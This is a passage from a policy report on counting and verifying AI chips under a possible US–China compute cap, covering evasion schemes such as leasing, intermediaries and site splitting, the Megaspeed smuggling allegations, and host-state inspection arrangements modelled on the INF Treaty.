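The arrangement might be cheap for some companies. Patel and colleagues say Gulf investors can raise money much more cheaply than American hyperscalers. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, 100,000 H100e and their share of the buildings cost about $1.9 billion, so each percentage point off the financing rate would save about $19 million a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the largest companies need the help, because they can borrow cheaply by selling bonds. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips would save more because they have weaker credit. But any seller would lose the chips' remaining value at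 the end of the lease and would depend on the new owner to renew it.

US export law would restrict the choice of buyer. G42 is on the approved list for the UAE until April 2027, but state-owned companies are not, so a sale in the UAE to a sovereign fund such as Mubadala would presumably need a license. The US government could deny licenses to prevent such sales, or grant them to lower the US total.

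The obvious remedy is to count leased chips toward the customer's country if the lease lasts longer than, say, a year. Companies could respond with 11-month leases that both parties expected to renew, so the rule would have to count renewals as part of the original lease. The rule would also cover many ordinary cloud contracts, because AI developers often reserve capacity for years. Counting chips by owner would then work much like counting them by user.

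Joint ventures would need a separate clause. If chips counted toward the majority owner's country, an American company could own 49 percent of a venture, with an Emirati fund owning the other 51 percent, and reserve all the computing power for itself by contract. None of the chips would count toward the US cap. Counting them by ownership share would only partly fix this, because the American company would still use all of the chips while only 49 percent counted.

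### Hiring a local operator

If the cap counted computing power by who operates the data center, an American company could avoid it by paying a local company to run its data center. The American company would still own the chips and use all of their computing power. In the UAE, for example, G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, could manage the building and Core42 could manage the chips. Chinese companies could use the same arrangement in Malaysia.

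Under this arrangement, an American company would pay the operator a management fee and also take on a security risk, because the operator's staff would have physical access to the machines. Patel and colleagues list bribery and planted employees among the threats to valuable models. The company might accept that risk for routine work but not for its newest model.

A treaty could define the operator as the company that decides what work the chips do, regardless of whose name is on the management contract. If Microsoft made those decisions and Core42 carried them out, Microsoft would be the operator. Companies that provide only space, power and cooling would then have to show inspectors that they didn't control the chips. There would still be disputes over who operates sites where several companies share control.

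### Using an intermediary

Under user counting, an American company could ask an Emirati company to rent chips for it. The data center's records would show an Emirati customer, and the chips would count toward neither country's cap unless inspectors found out who used them. A longer chain of companies would make the user harder to identify, but each intermediary would want a fee and could learn about the American company's business.

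Patel and colleagues write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the main components of Huawei's Ascend chips to fill orders from Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company. If they are right, a manufacturer can check its direct customer and still not know who the chips are for.

A treaty could borrow wording from the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. According to National Law Review, the rule's introduction says that checks on who owns a data center's customers should keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

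Such checks also burden businesses that follow the rules. Suppliers and data centers may need to know much more about their customers' customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to ask, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Under a mutual cap, American customers would face the same questions as Chinese ones.

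### Having a foreign company train the model

OpenAI could pay an Emirati company to train a model on Emirati chips and then license the finished model. If the Emirati company counted as the user under the treaty, the training would not add to the US total. A Chinese developer could make the same arrangement with a company in Malaysia.

This would be risky for a leading developer, because it would have to share some of its methods or data and the foreign company would have a copy of the model. The developer could hire its former employees to run the foreign company, but inspectors might then reasonably treat the two as one business.

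The November rule also covers companies that train or provide models for Chinese companies, not just the direct customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A cap could similarly count the chips used for training toward the country of the company that commissioned it. Advance payment or exclusive rights to the model would be good evidence that a company commissioned the training.

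The clause shouldn't cover every license. Mistral, the French developer, might train one model and sell access to customers in many countries who hadn't ordered the training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would make a broad clause even less workable. Business Standard reports that Chinese open-weight models are popular with small and medium-sized American businesses. It would make little sense to count the chips that trained those models toward the US total because one of those businesses had downloaded one. Even a narrow clause would burden some ordinary work, such as joint research and custom models for large customers.

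### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies already rent chips abroad on a large scale. Data centers in Southeast Asia have increasingly served Chinese customers since the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, according to Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia. This renting was not clearly illegal, although US officials now say a 2023 rule already covered some of it.

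A data center in Malaysia called A201 will open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. Unless the Chinese company owned or operated the site, the site's chips would count toward China only if chips were counted by who uses them.

A weaker claim comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Business Standard, he wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from export to China. Even if he is right, his claim as reported doesn't establish whether the companies rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China. Territorial counting would include only the smuggled ones in China's total.

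#### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*. Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and supplied them to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a New York Times report summarized in 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*

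Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024.

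The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating too. 聯合新聞網 reports that American officials who visited a data center of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, saw chips still in their boxes and suspected that some might go to China, but had no firm proof.

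Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia said it had permission from the Commerce Department.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. In their joint statement of November 2026, the two US departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

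Under territorial counting, the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia would count toward neither capped country. Owner counting would also leave them out if Nvidia is right about the shareholders and Megaspeed owns the chips. Under user counting, Alibaba's share would count toward China's total, even if every allegation of smuggling proved false. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, territorial counting would add them to China's total, but inspectors would first have to find them.

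### Splitting capacity across sites

A treaty would probably exempt small data centers to save work for companies and inspectors. If it exempted sites below 10,000 H100e, a company could spread its chips over many such sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. All 20 would be exempt, so none of those chips would count toward the company's total.

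*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a similar practice "compute structuring", after the way money launderers split payments to avoid reporting rules. Its example is a company that divides one training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the threshold.

Rules about a site's main customer have the same weakness. In November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access to AI servers*. Under such a rule, a Chinese company could take up to 49,000 of the 100,000 H100e at one site, then another 49,000 at a second.

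A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive. Under the November rule, a Chinese company that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to split them across 133 sites, with no more than 757 at each, to stay below the threshold. Newer equipment reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed it.

#### Can the pieces train one model?

A company can get around a cap on its installed stock of chips by splitting them across sites, even if the sites are never used together. The chips at each site can be used to answer customers' questions or run separate experiments, so they still add to what the company can do. The company needs good connections between sites only to train one very large model on all of them.

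Training across sites is difficult because the chips have to keep combining their results. Usually, each group of chips calculates adjustments to the model from its own part of the data, then shares them with the other groups before continuing. Connections inside a data center are fast enough for this, but connections between distant cities often leave chips waiting. The site with the least memory can also limit the model's size (*FoMoE*, 2026).

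Developers have still made progress. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that Google trained Gemini across several data centers, while another project, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That model is small compared with the leading ones. Researchers are also working on the problem with Chinese hardware. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested training across three data centers with 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but a test of that size gives little evidence of how well training would work with 100,000 chips.

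A company that trains one model at sites in several countries isn't necessarily trying to evade a cap. Power limits give companies a reason to spread training across sites, and data laws can give them another. *ScaleAcross* (2026) explains that training this way can keep data within a country's borders while chips elsewhere contribute to the same model.

The evidence suggests that a few large, well-connected sites can train a leading model together, but it doesn't show that 133 small rented sites could. Negotiators still shouldn't assume that small sites can't, because the methods for training across sites are improving and inference doesn't need them.

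The November rule already adds up capacity across linked sites, and digital links can count, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This works for training spread across linked sites, but it could miss a company that rents 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. A cap could avoid this by counting all the compute a company uses worldwide and exempting only companies with small totals.

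Small data centers would then have to report how much capacity large customers used. Lowering the size limit for exempt sites would also reduce splitting, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

### Turning uncounted chips to American training

Some chips that the cap rightly excludes could still become American compute later. Suppose the treaty counts by user and Emirati companies use 1 million H100e at the Abu Dhabi campus. In a crisis, OpenAI could rent them all. That would give the United States 5 percent more compute than a cap of 20 million H100e allows, or 20 percent more than a cap of 5 million.

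We can only infer how fast this could happen. Copying a 5-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour, though training data could take much longer. The operator would also have to move its existing customers or cancel their contracts. If the operator was willing and the chips were already connected as one large cluster, the switch might take days or weeks. Chips set up in small groups to run models for users might need new cabling first, which could take months. The Emirati plan to spread later phases over several sites would slow the switch further.

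The UAE could refuse. It has close economic ties with China, so it might prefer to stay neutral. ChinaTalk notes that the host can cut off the power at any time. Brookings says host governments may also have legal powers to make companies change their operations, and could use their leverage during a diplomatic dispute.

The Emirati government could seize the chips. Washington could respond by refusing new chips and support, and the presence of American forces in the UAE would give both governments reasons to avoid a break in relations. But the United States could not quickly replace a large training cluster. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 and has a seat on its board, might influence G42's decisions, but it couldn't overrule the Emirati government.

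The possibility that the UAE would refuse only slightly reassures China, since the UAE might also agree. American officials, meanwhile, would worry that the UAE could rent the same chips to Chinese companies. The November rule now restricts such rentals, but Beijing would probably want relief from it as part of a deal.

A treaty could require notice before a large block of chips switched from an uncounted user to an American or Chinese one, and count those chips from the first day of the new use. The November rule has a similar provision for installed chips whose use changes, as National Law Review explains. Thirty days' notice would give the other side some warning, but it would inconvenience cloud customers who need extra capacity quickly. It would do little to stop a government that had already decided to leave the treaty.

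### Comparing the clauses

| Clause | What it would stop | What could still get through | Ordinary business it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved chips keep counting at home for three years | Shipping existing chips abroad | New chips that go straight to the Gulf | Sales of used chips |
| Long leases count as ownership | Sale and leaseback | Short leases with informal promises to renew | Long cloud contracts |
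| The operator is whoever decides what the chips do | Hiring a local company as operator in name only | Sites with shared control | Companies that rent out space and power |
| Access "to or for" a company counts, even through others | Intermediaries and shell companies | Chains of companies with false records | Cloud companies and all their large customers |
| Commissioned training counts toward the customer's country | Training abroad and licensing the model back | Informal agreements to buy a model later | Custom models and joint research |
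| All of a company's sites count together | Splitting capacity across small sites | Companies that hide a common owner | Small data centers with large customers |
| Large changes of user require notice | Secret preparation for a sudden switch | A government that leaves the treaty | Customers with urgent needs |

If the treaty counts chips by user, it doesn't need the first three clauses, because moving a chip, selling it or hiring someone else to run it doesn't change which company uses it. The treaty would still need the clauses on intermediaries, commissioned training, splitting and changes of user, which require the most information from private companies. The November rule already requires data centers to collect some of this information about Chinese customers, so extending the checks to American customers would be less work than starting from nothing.

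Counting by territory is much simpler, but a clause on chips moved abroad would leave the largest gap open, because American companies could still put new chips in the Gulf. A general promise not to circumvent the cap, like the one in SALT II, would burden companies least. It would give each government grounds to object to schemes the negotiators hadn't foreseen, although the two sides could still disagree about what the promise covered.

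## What would host states have to agree to, and could inspectors check the sites?

Inspectors would need the UAE's permission to visit Stargate UAE, and the United States and China couldn't give that permission on its behalf. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The UAE could therefore refuse entry to Chinese inspectors even if a US–China treaty provided for their visit.

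The US government could order Oracle or OpenAI to hand over documents about the chips they use in Abu Dhabi, but it could not order G42 to admit inspectors. Without inspections, China would have to trust that the documents were complete. China would also struggle to claim a right to enter the sites without contradicting its own principle of cyber sovereignty.

### How Western Europe admitted Soviet inspectors

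The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1987, when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of the American missiles were at bases in Western Europe. The US government could not by itself guarantee Soviet inspectors access to those bases, so the allies' authorization "had to be obtained", according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

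The governments solved the problem with three sets of documents:

- In the treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, the two superpowers gave each other the right to inspect missile sites, including those in third countries.
- On 11 December, Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the Basing Country Agreement with the United States and promised to admit the inspectors.
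- Each host also exchanged notes directly with the inspecting country. Britain and the Soviet Union did so on 21 December. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, exchanged notes with the United States.

The hosts accepted tight deadlines under the Basing Country Agreement, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). A host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight after hearing that the Soviet Union had filed a flight plan. Once the Soviet team named the base it wanted to see, the host had to get the team there within nine hours. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours, with a possible extension of up to eight hours. A host could object to an individual inspector who had a criminal record or had previously been expelled, but it had no general right to refuse a visit.

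In return, the hosts kept control over much of the process surrounding an inspection. Their own laws still applied except where the agreement said otherwise. They could choose the route from the airport to the base, nominate officials to join the escort, and examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans. They could impound any item unrelated to the inspection. The United States also promised to get the hosts' consent before accepting changes to the inspection rules that affected them.

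Britain consented to Soviet inspections on the sole condition that Moscow promise its officials would strictly follow the inspection protocol while in Britain (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 1991). Britain never joined the treaty, and inspectors could visit only the American facilities at two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Nuclear bases inspection*).

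Twenty Soviet inspectors landed at Greenham Common in July 1988 to count cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). By February 1989 Soviet inspectors had visited Britain three times, and a defense minister told Parliament that the inspection system had operated satisfactorily (Hansard, 1989).

A compute cap could use the same structure: a US–China treaty, an access agreement between the United States and the UAE, and an exchange of notes between the UAE and China. Sites in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent would need equivalent agreements so that American inspectors could visit them.

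Data centers abroad differ from US missile bases abroad mainly in who owns the equipment. The United States could remain fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its bases because it controlled the missiles on them. It could similarly take responsibility to China for a data center that Microsoft owns and runs in the UAE. But G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so the Emirati government would have to answer to China for part of the site.

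The 1987 agreements also lasted only 13 years, which was enough because both countries had to destroy their missiles within three years. Chips under a cap would stay in use and companies would keep replacing them, so the host's consent would have to last as long as the cap did.

### Three roles for a host state

A host state could agree only to let inspectors in. The UAE, for example, would give them access to the chips that American or Chinese companies owned or used, whichever the cap counted, and could add as many chips of its own as it liked. The UAE would give up little, and the agreement would be quick to negotiate. But China would still have to worry that OpenAI could one day rent the uncounted Emirati chips.

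The UAE could instead accept a limit of its own without joining the treaty. West Germany did something similar during the INF talks. It owned Pershing IA missiles whose warheads the United States held, and Moscow wanted the treaty to cover those warheads. Washington refused to negotiate about other countries' weapons. In August 1987 West Germany announced that it would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The announcement was separate from the treaty and not legally binding, but it helped resolve the dispute.

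An Emirati pledge could work the same way. Suppose the UAE promised to keep no more than 2.5 million H100e (an invented figure) on its territory for as long as the cap lasted. That would leave room for the completed Stargate UAE, at about 2 million, and almost 500,000 H100e for everyone else, but it would rule out most of the rest of the 5 GW campus. The UAE would presumably want something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips, and China would probably want a more binding promise than West Germany's.

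The UAE and Saudi Arabia could instead join as full parties, each with its own allowance, a vote on amendments and access to the other parties' declarations. This would leave the fewest gaps, and inspectors could also check Emirati and Saudi sites that have no American or Chinese customers. But other host states, such as Malaysia and Finland, could then demand to join too, and a treaty that needs many ratifications is easier to block, as happened with the adapted CFE treaty.

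A promise of American chips would be a stronger incentive for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE, because Saudi Arabia still needs US licenses for them. Washington still has some leverage over the Emirati firm G42, whose approval is temporary.

Negotiators could probably get no more than access in a first agreement, and that would be enough while Stargate UAE has only its first two buildings. A limit on the host would matter more if the campus's later phases go ahead.

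### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia want

The UAE wants to sell AI as well as use it. Its AI minister has said it wants to provide solutions for countries that can't develop their own, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. A limit on Emirati chips would restrict that business. Counting OpenAI's chips in the UAE toward the US total would be less of a problem for the UAE, unless American companies responded by giving up their Gulf sites before their other sites.

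The UAE also has reasons to stay on good terms with China. Its government services platform, TAMM, runs on cloud services from China's Tencent. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped it win Microsoft's investment. But Lawfare points out that control of those stakes passed to another investment vehicle overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, who also oversees G42.

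These ties could make it easier for the UAE to admit Chinese inspectors, since that would show it was not simply part of an American bloc. They also explain why American officials might object. Lawfare suggests that Washington should make chip sales conditional on the Gulf states replacing Chinese cloud services and investing less in Chinese AI. Washington would find it awkward to impose those conditions on the UAE while asking it to admit Chinese government inspectors.

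Saudi Arabia is building up computing power for its own government. It declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and its government-run Hexagon data center has a capacity of 480 MW, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI*. That capacity is more than twice that of Stargate UAE's first two buildings, although megawatts alone don't show how many AI chips Hexagon has. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips from Humain, and a draft policy would make AI the default option for public services.

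Saudi Arabia also wants foreign customers. In September 2026 it was offering AI companies computing capacity, capital and access to its market, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). DGA Group, an advisory firm, says mega-projects and the recent regional conflict have strained the country's finances and made the need for income from technology more urgent.

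Saudi Arabia also has Chinese partners. In 2024, the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Huawei's cloud business has been helping the Saudi government build a big data platform.

A limit based on current capacity would disadvantage Saudi Arabia because most of its planned AI data centers haven't been built. It would probably ask for an allowance based on Humain's target of more than 6 GW by 2034. China would have good reason to refuse, since an allowance that large would leave plenty of spare capacity for US firms to rent. Letting inspectors in without accepting a limit would avoid that dispute for several years.

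### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

A Saudi proposal could make it harder to count data centers toward the cap and to inspect them. In April 2025 the kingdom published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies run data centers in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes these "data embassies" as private data centers for a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services.

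Estonia and Luxembourg created the first data embassy through a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. A small country might want one so that its records survive an attack or disaster at home. Saudi Arabia's planned data embassy law has a more commercial purpose. Before Nvidia announced its first large Saudi sale in May 2025, analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that the law would help the kingdom get AI chips that US export controls were keeping out.

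Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three types of hub: private, extended and virtual. A foreign state, which the draft calls the guest country, would be the sole operator of a private hub (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025).

The Hub Law does not appear to have passed. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as a draft. DGA Group's July 2026 survey lists nine new Saudi policies, guidelines and consultations on AI and data, but not the Hub Law. No news of its adoption had appeared by late November.

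If it did pass, a data embassy would still be on Saudi territory, just as an ordinary embassy is. Chips in an American data embassy in Riyadh would therefore not count toward the US total under territorial counting. Applying foreign law to the data would not change who owned or used the chips, so it would not affect counts by owner or user either.

The treaty's wording could change this. If a cap covered chips within a country's "jurisdiction", as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does for large clusters, China could argue that chips in an American data embassy were under US jurisdiction. The argument would be strongest for a private hub operated by the US government. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by specifying that every data embassy counts toward its guest country's cap.

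Saudi Arabia would have to let Chinese inspectors into the country, and the United States would probably have to let them into the hub. If foreign law also protected the customer records there, Saudi officials might be unable to hand them over. The draft's aim of attracting technology "for peaceful purposes and uses", quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives inspectors no right of entry. A treaty would need to rule out data embassy status as a reason to refuse an inspection.

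### Checking a site step by step

Inspectors would have to find a site, count its chips and check that the chips stayed there. Depending on the counting rule, they might also need to know who owned the chips and who used them.

| Step | Main evidence | Needed for territorial counting? | Needed for user counting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Declarations, import records, satellite images | Yes | Yes |
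| Count the chips | Visits, serial numbers, power use | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm their location | Cameras, seals, on-chip checks | Yes | Yes |
| Establish the owner | Invoices, leases, company registers | No | No |
| Learn who uses them | Customer contracts and records of reserved capacity | No | Yes |

Territorial counting requires the first three steps only in places that have a limit. If the cap applied only to the United States and China, inspectors wouldn't need to visit the Gulf unless one side wanted proof that chips reported as moved abroad had left. User counting requires visits to the Gulf from the start, because OpenAI's chips there would be part of the US total.

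#### Finding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites can identify large data centers by their cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes them from other buildings. Below about 10 MW, inspectors would rely more on building permits, sales records, informants and intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the sites that matter get smaller, the search for hidden sites is the first part of an AI agreement to fail.

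They also find that this search is needed mainly at the beginning. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, none can reach a hidden site later. This is comparatively easy in the Gulf because the region imports its advanced chips. Inspectors could add up shipments to the UAE, subtract any chips that had left or worn out, and compare the result with the chips at declared sites. The comparison would miss smuggled chips, since they would not appear in the shipment records.

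#### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections the method governments could use immediately. At Stargate UAE, inspectors could walk through the halls, count the racks, and open some of them to check serial numbers against the declaration.

Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to hold 253,000 H100e. If each chip performed like a B200, that would be about 111,000 chips, or roughly 1,550 racks of 72. Opening them all would take a long time, but a random sample would do. If a fraction *f* of the racks contained something other than the declared chips, the chance of finding at least one of them by opening *n* racks would be about:

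1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the racks were falsely declared, opening 60 would reveal at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. At 15 minutes per rack, a single team could do this in 15 hours, within the 24 hours that Soviet inspectors had at each base. The falsely declared racks would amount to about 12,600 H100e if they were full of B200s. The method works only if the inspectors choose the racks and can see every hall. Inspectors could also check a site's power use, because extra chips need extra electricity.

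#### Confirming the location

The owner could move the chips after the inspectors left. To prevent this, inspectors could install cameras and put tamper-evident seals on the racks.

A newer method would verify a chip's location over a network. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server there.

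Delaying a chip's response can make the chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer. However, anyone who extracted the chip's key could put it in a device near the server and move the chip elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart expect chips would first need better protection against tampering. Governments could use newly made chips or add a second processor to existing ones.

A network check can reveal a chip's general location without giving its exact address. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirati government might prefer this to a treaty database with the coordinates of every data center. It would still have to accept at least one visit, since the check can't show whether a data hall contains other chips that never respond.

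#### Establishing the owner

Inspectors would mostly use documents to establish who owns the chips, and at Stargate UAE they would particularly want to see any lease between G42 and its American partners. If the cap counted compute by user instead, they would not need to check who owns the chips, but they would have to do similar research on the customers.

#### Learning who uses the chips

Identifying a chip's user is the hardest part of monitoring a data center from outside. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but only two would require compute providers to verify their customers' identities. Most of the proposals aim to prevent dangerous training, and the nationality of the company responsible matters less for that purpose.

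The records needed to count compute by user could still be less sensitive than those needed to limit training runs. To divide up a data center, inspectors would need to know, for example, that OpenAI reserved half the chips, but not what it did with them. They could therefore avoid having to rerun secret work on a computer that both sides trust. A neutral auditor could read the contracts at the site and tell the two governments only how much capacity American, Chinese and other customers had reserved.

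Contracts can mislead inspectors if a customer is acting for someone else. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections would help, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for many kinds of agreement. An engineer in Abu Dhabi would probably know whose models the chips were running. For this to work, the UAE would have to promise not to prosecute employees who talked to inspectors, and companies would have to release those employees from confidentiality clauses.

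### What US–UAE security terms already record

The United States and the UAE have already started on some of this. Their AI partnership includes shared commitments to protect critical technology, and as of January 2026 they were still setting up working groups to monitor these commitments (Hussain, *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, 2026). The UAE also has the Gulf's only export control system for goods with both civilian and military uses.

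The July exemption and the November rule on remote access already require exporters to check who is buying the chips and who will use them. Exporters' records could show who bought the chips and whether significant capacity went to Chinese companies. They might not show what share each of the other customers used, which user counting requires.

The United States also puts location trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers. Hussain proposes making trackers a formal part of the arrangement with the UAE and having the UAE report on the chips' status after each shipment, which suggests that the arrangement did not yet require either. A tracker in the packaging would stop being useful once technicians unpacked the chips.

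China cannot see any of these records, and the two governments designed the security terms to keep the chips away from China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a total based on the records without a way to test it. Inspectors could compare the chips at a site with the US export records for that site. A match would also make the records for other sites more believable.

### Could Chinese inspectors enter halls that American companies run?

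The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because each superpower was willing to have the other's inspectors stationed at a sensitive factory on its own territory. Soviet inspectors could visit bases in Europe and keep a permanent watch on Hercules Plant #1 in Magna, Utah, where workers had made parts of Pershing II missiles. American inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory in Votkinsk, Russia.

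The inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh and measure vehicles as they left, but had to let a vehicle go without looking inside if it was too small or light to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. A similar rule for data centers could keep inspectors out of any hall whose power supply was too weak to run a significant number of AI chips.

Inspectors could count racks without learning a model's weights, but a trained inspector could learn how the US firm connected and cooled its chips, and might look for ways to break in later. American officials could reduce these risks by covering cables, banning phones and personal equipment, and having engineers open the racks while the inspectors watched. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so Washington would probably need to create an exemption for the inspections.

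If Washington still refused to admit Chinese inspectors, the two sides could agree on inspectors from a neutral country or an international body. China could choose which racks they opened and watch on video. This would give China less assurance than sending its own people, but the UAE might accept it more readily, since neither American nor Chinese officials would be inspecting its largest data center.

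Reciprocity would probably keep China's demands modest. If Chinese inspectors could open racks in Abu Dhabi, American inspectors would expect to do the same in Guizhou, and in Johor if Malaysia agreed. Beijing would have to decide whether checking OpenAI's share of one campus was worth opening its own data centers to the Americans.

### Dispersed and underground sites

The Emirati plan to spread the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites would slow inspections but would not hide much. If the remaining 4 GW went to ten sites of 400 MW each, satellites could easily detect all of them. To bring each site down to 10 MW, the UAE would need at least 400 sites, which would be expensive and impractical.

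More sites would require more visits, though. If China had the right to ten inspections a year, it could visit one campus almost every month, but each of 20 sites only once every two years on average. Negotiators could allow more inspections as the number of sites grows. They could also agree to cameras or on-chip checks between visits.

Underground data centers are harder to assess by satellite. Nearly all the electricity their chips use still turns into heat, so a 100 MW data center inside a mountain would have to release about 100 MW of heat through vents, pipes or cooling towers. Satellites might detect that equipment, but they couldn't show whether the site contained AI chips or ordinary servers.

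An underground site does have the advantage that it usually has few entrances to monitor. Inspectors could check deliveries there, as the American inspectors did with departing vehicles at Votkinsk, and keep a running count of the chips without entering the halls. This would suit sites that hold Emirati military data, since the UAE would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors inside. But inspectors would have to staff the entrances from before the first chips arrived until the cap ended.

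If the UAE refused to allow inspectors even at the entrance, the treaty could count the site as if American companies used all of it. At the density Epoch AI expects in the later buildings of Stargate UAE, a closed 100 MW site would add about 221,000 H100e to the US total. Washington would then have a strong reason to persuade the UAE to accept the inspectors. It could also fairly complain, because it might lose part of its allowance to an Emirati military site that no American company had ever used.
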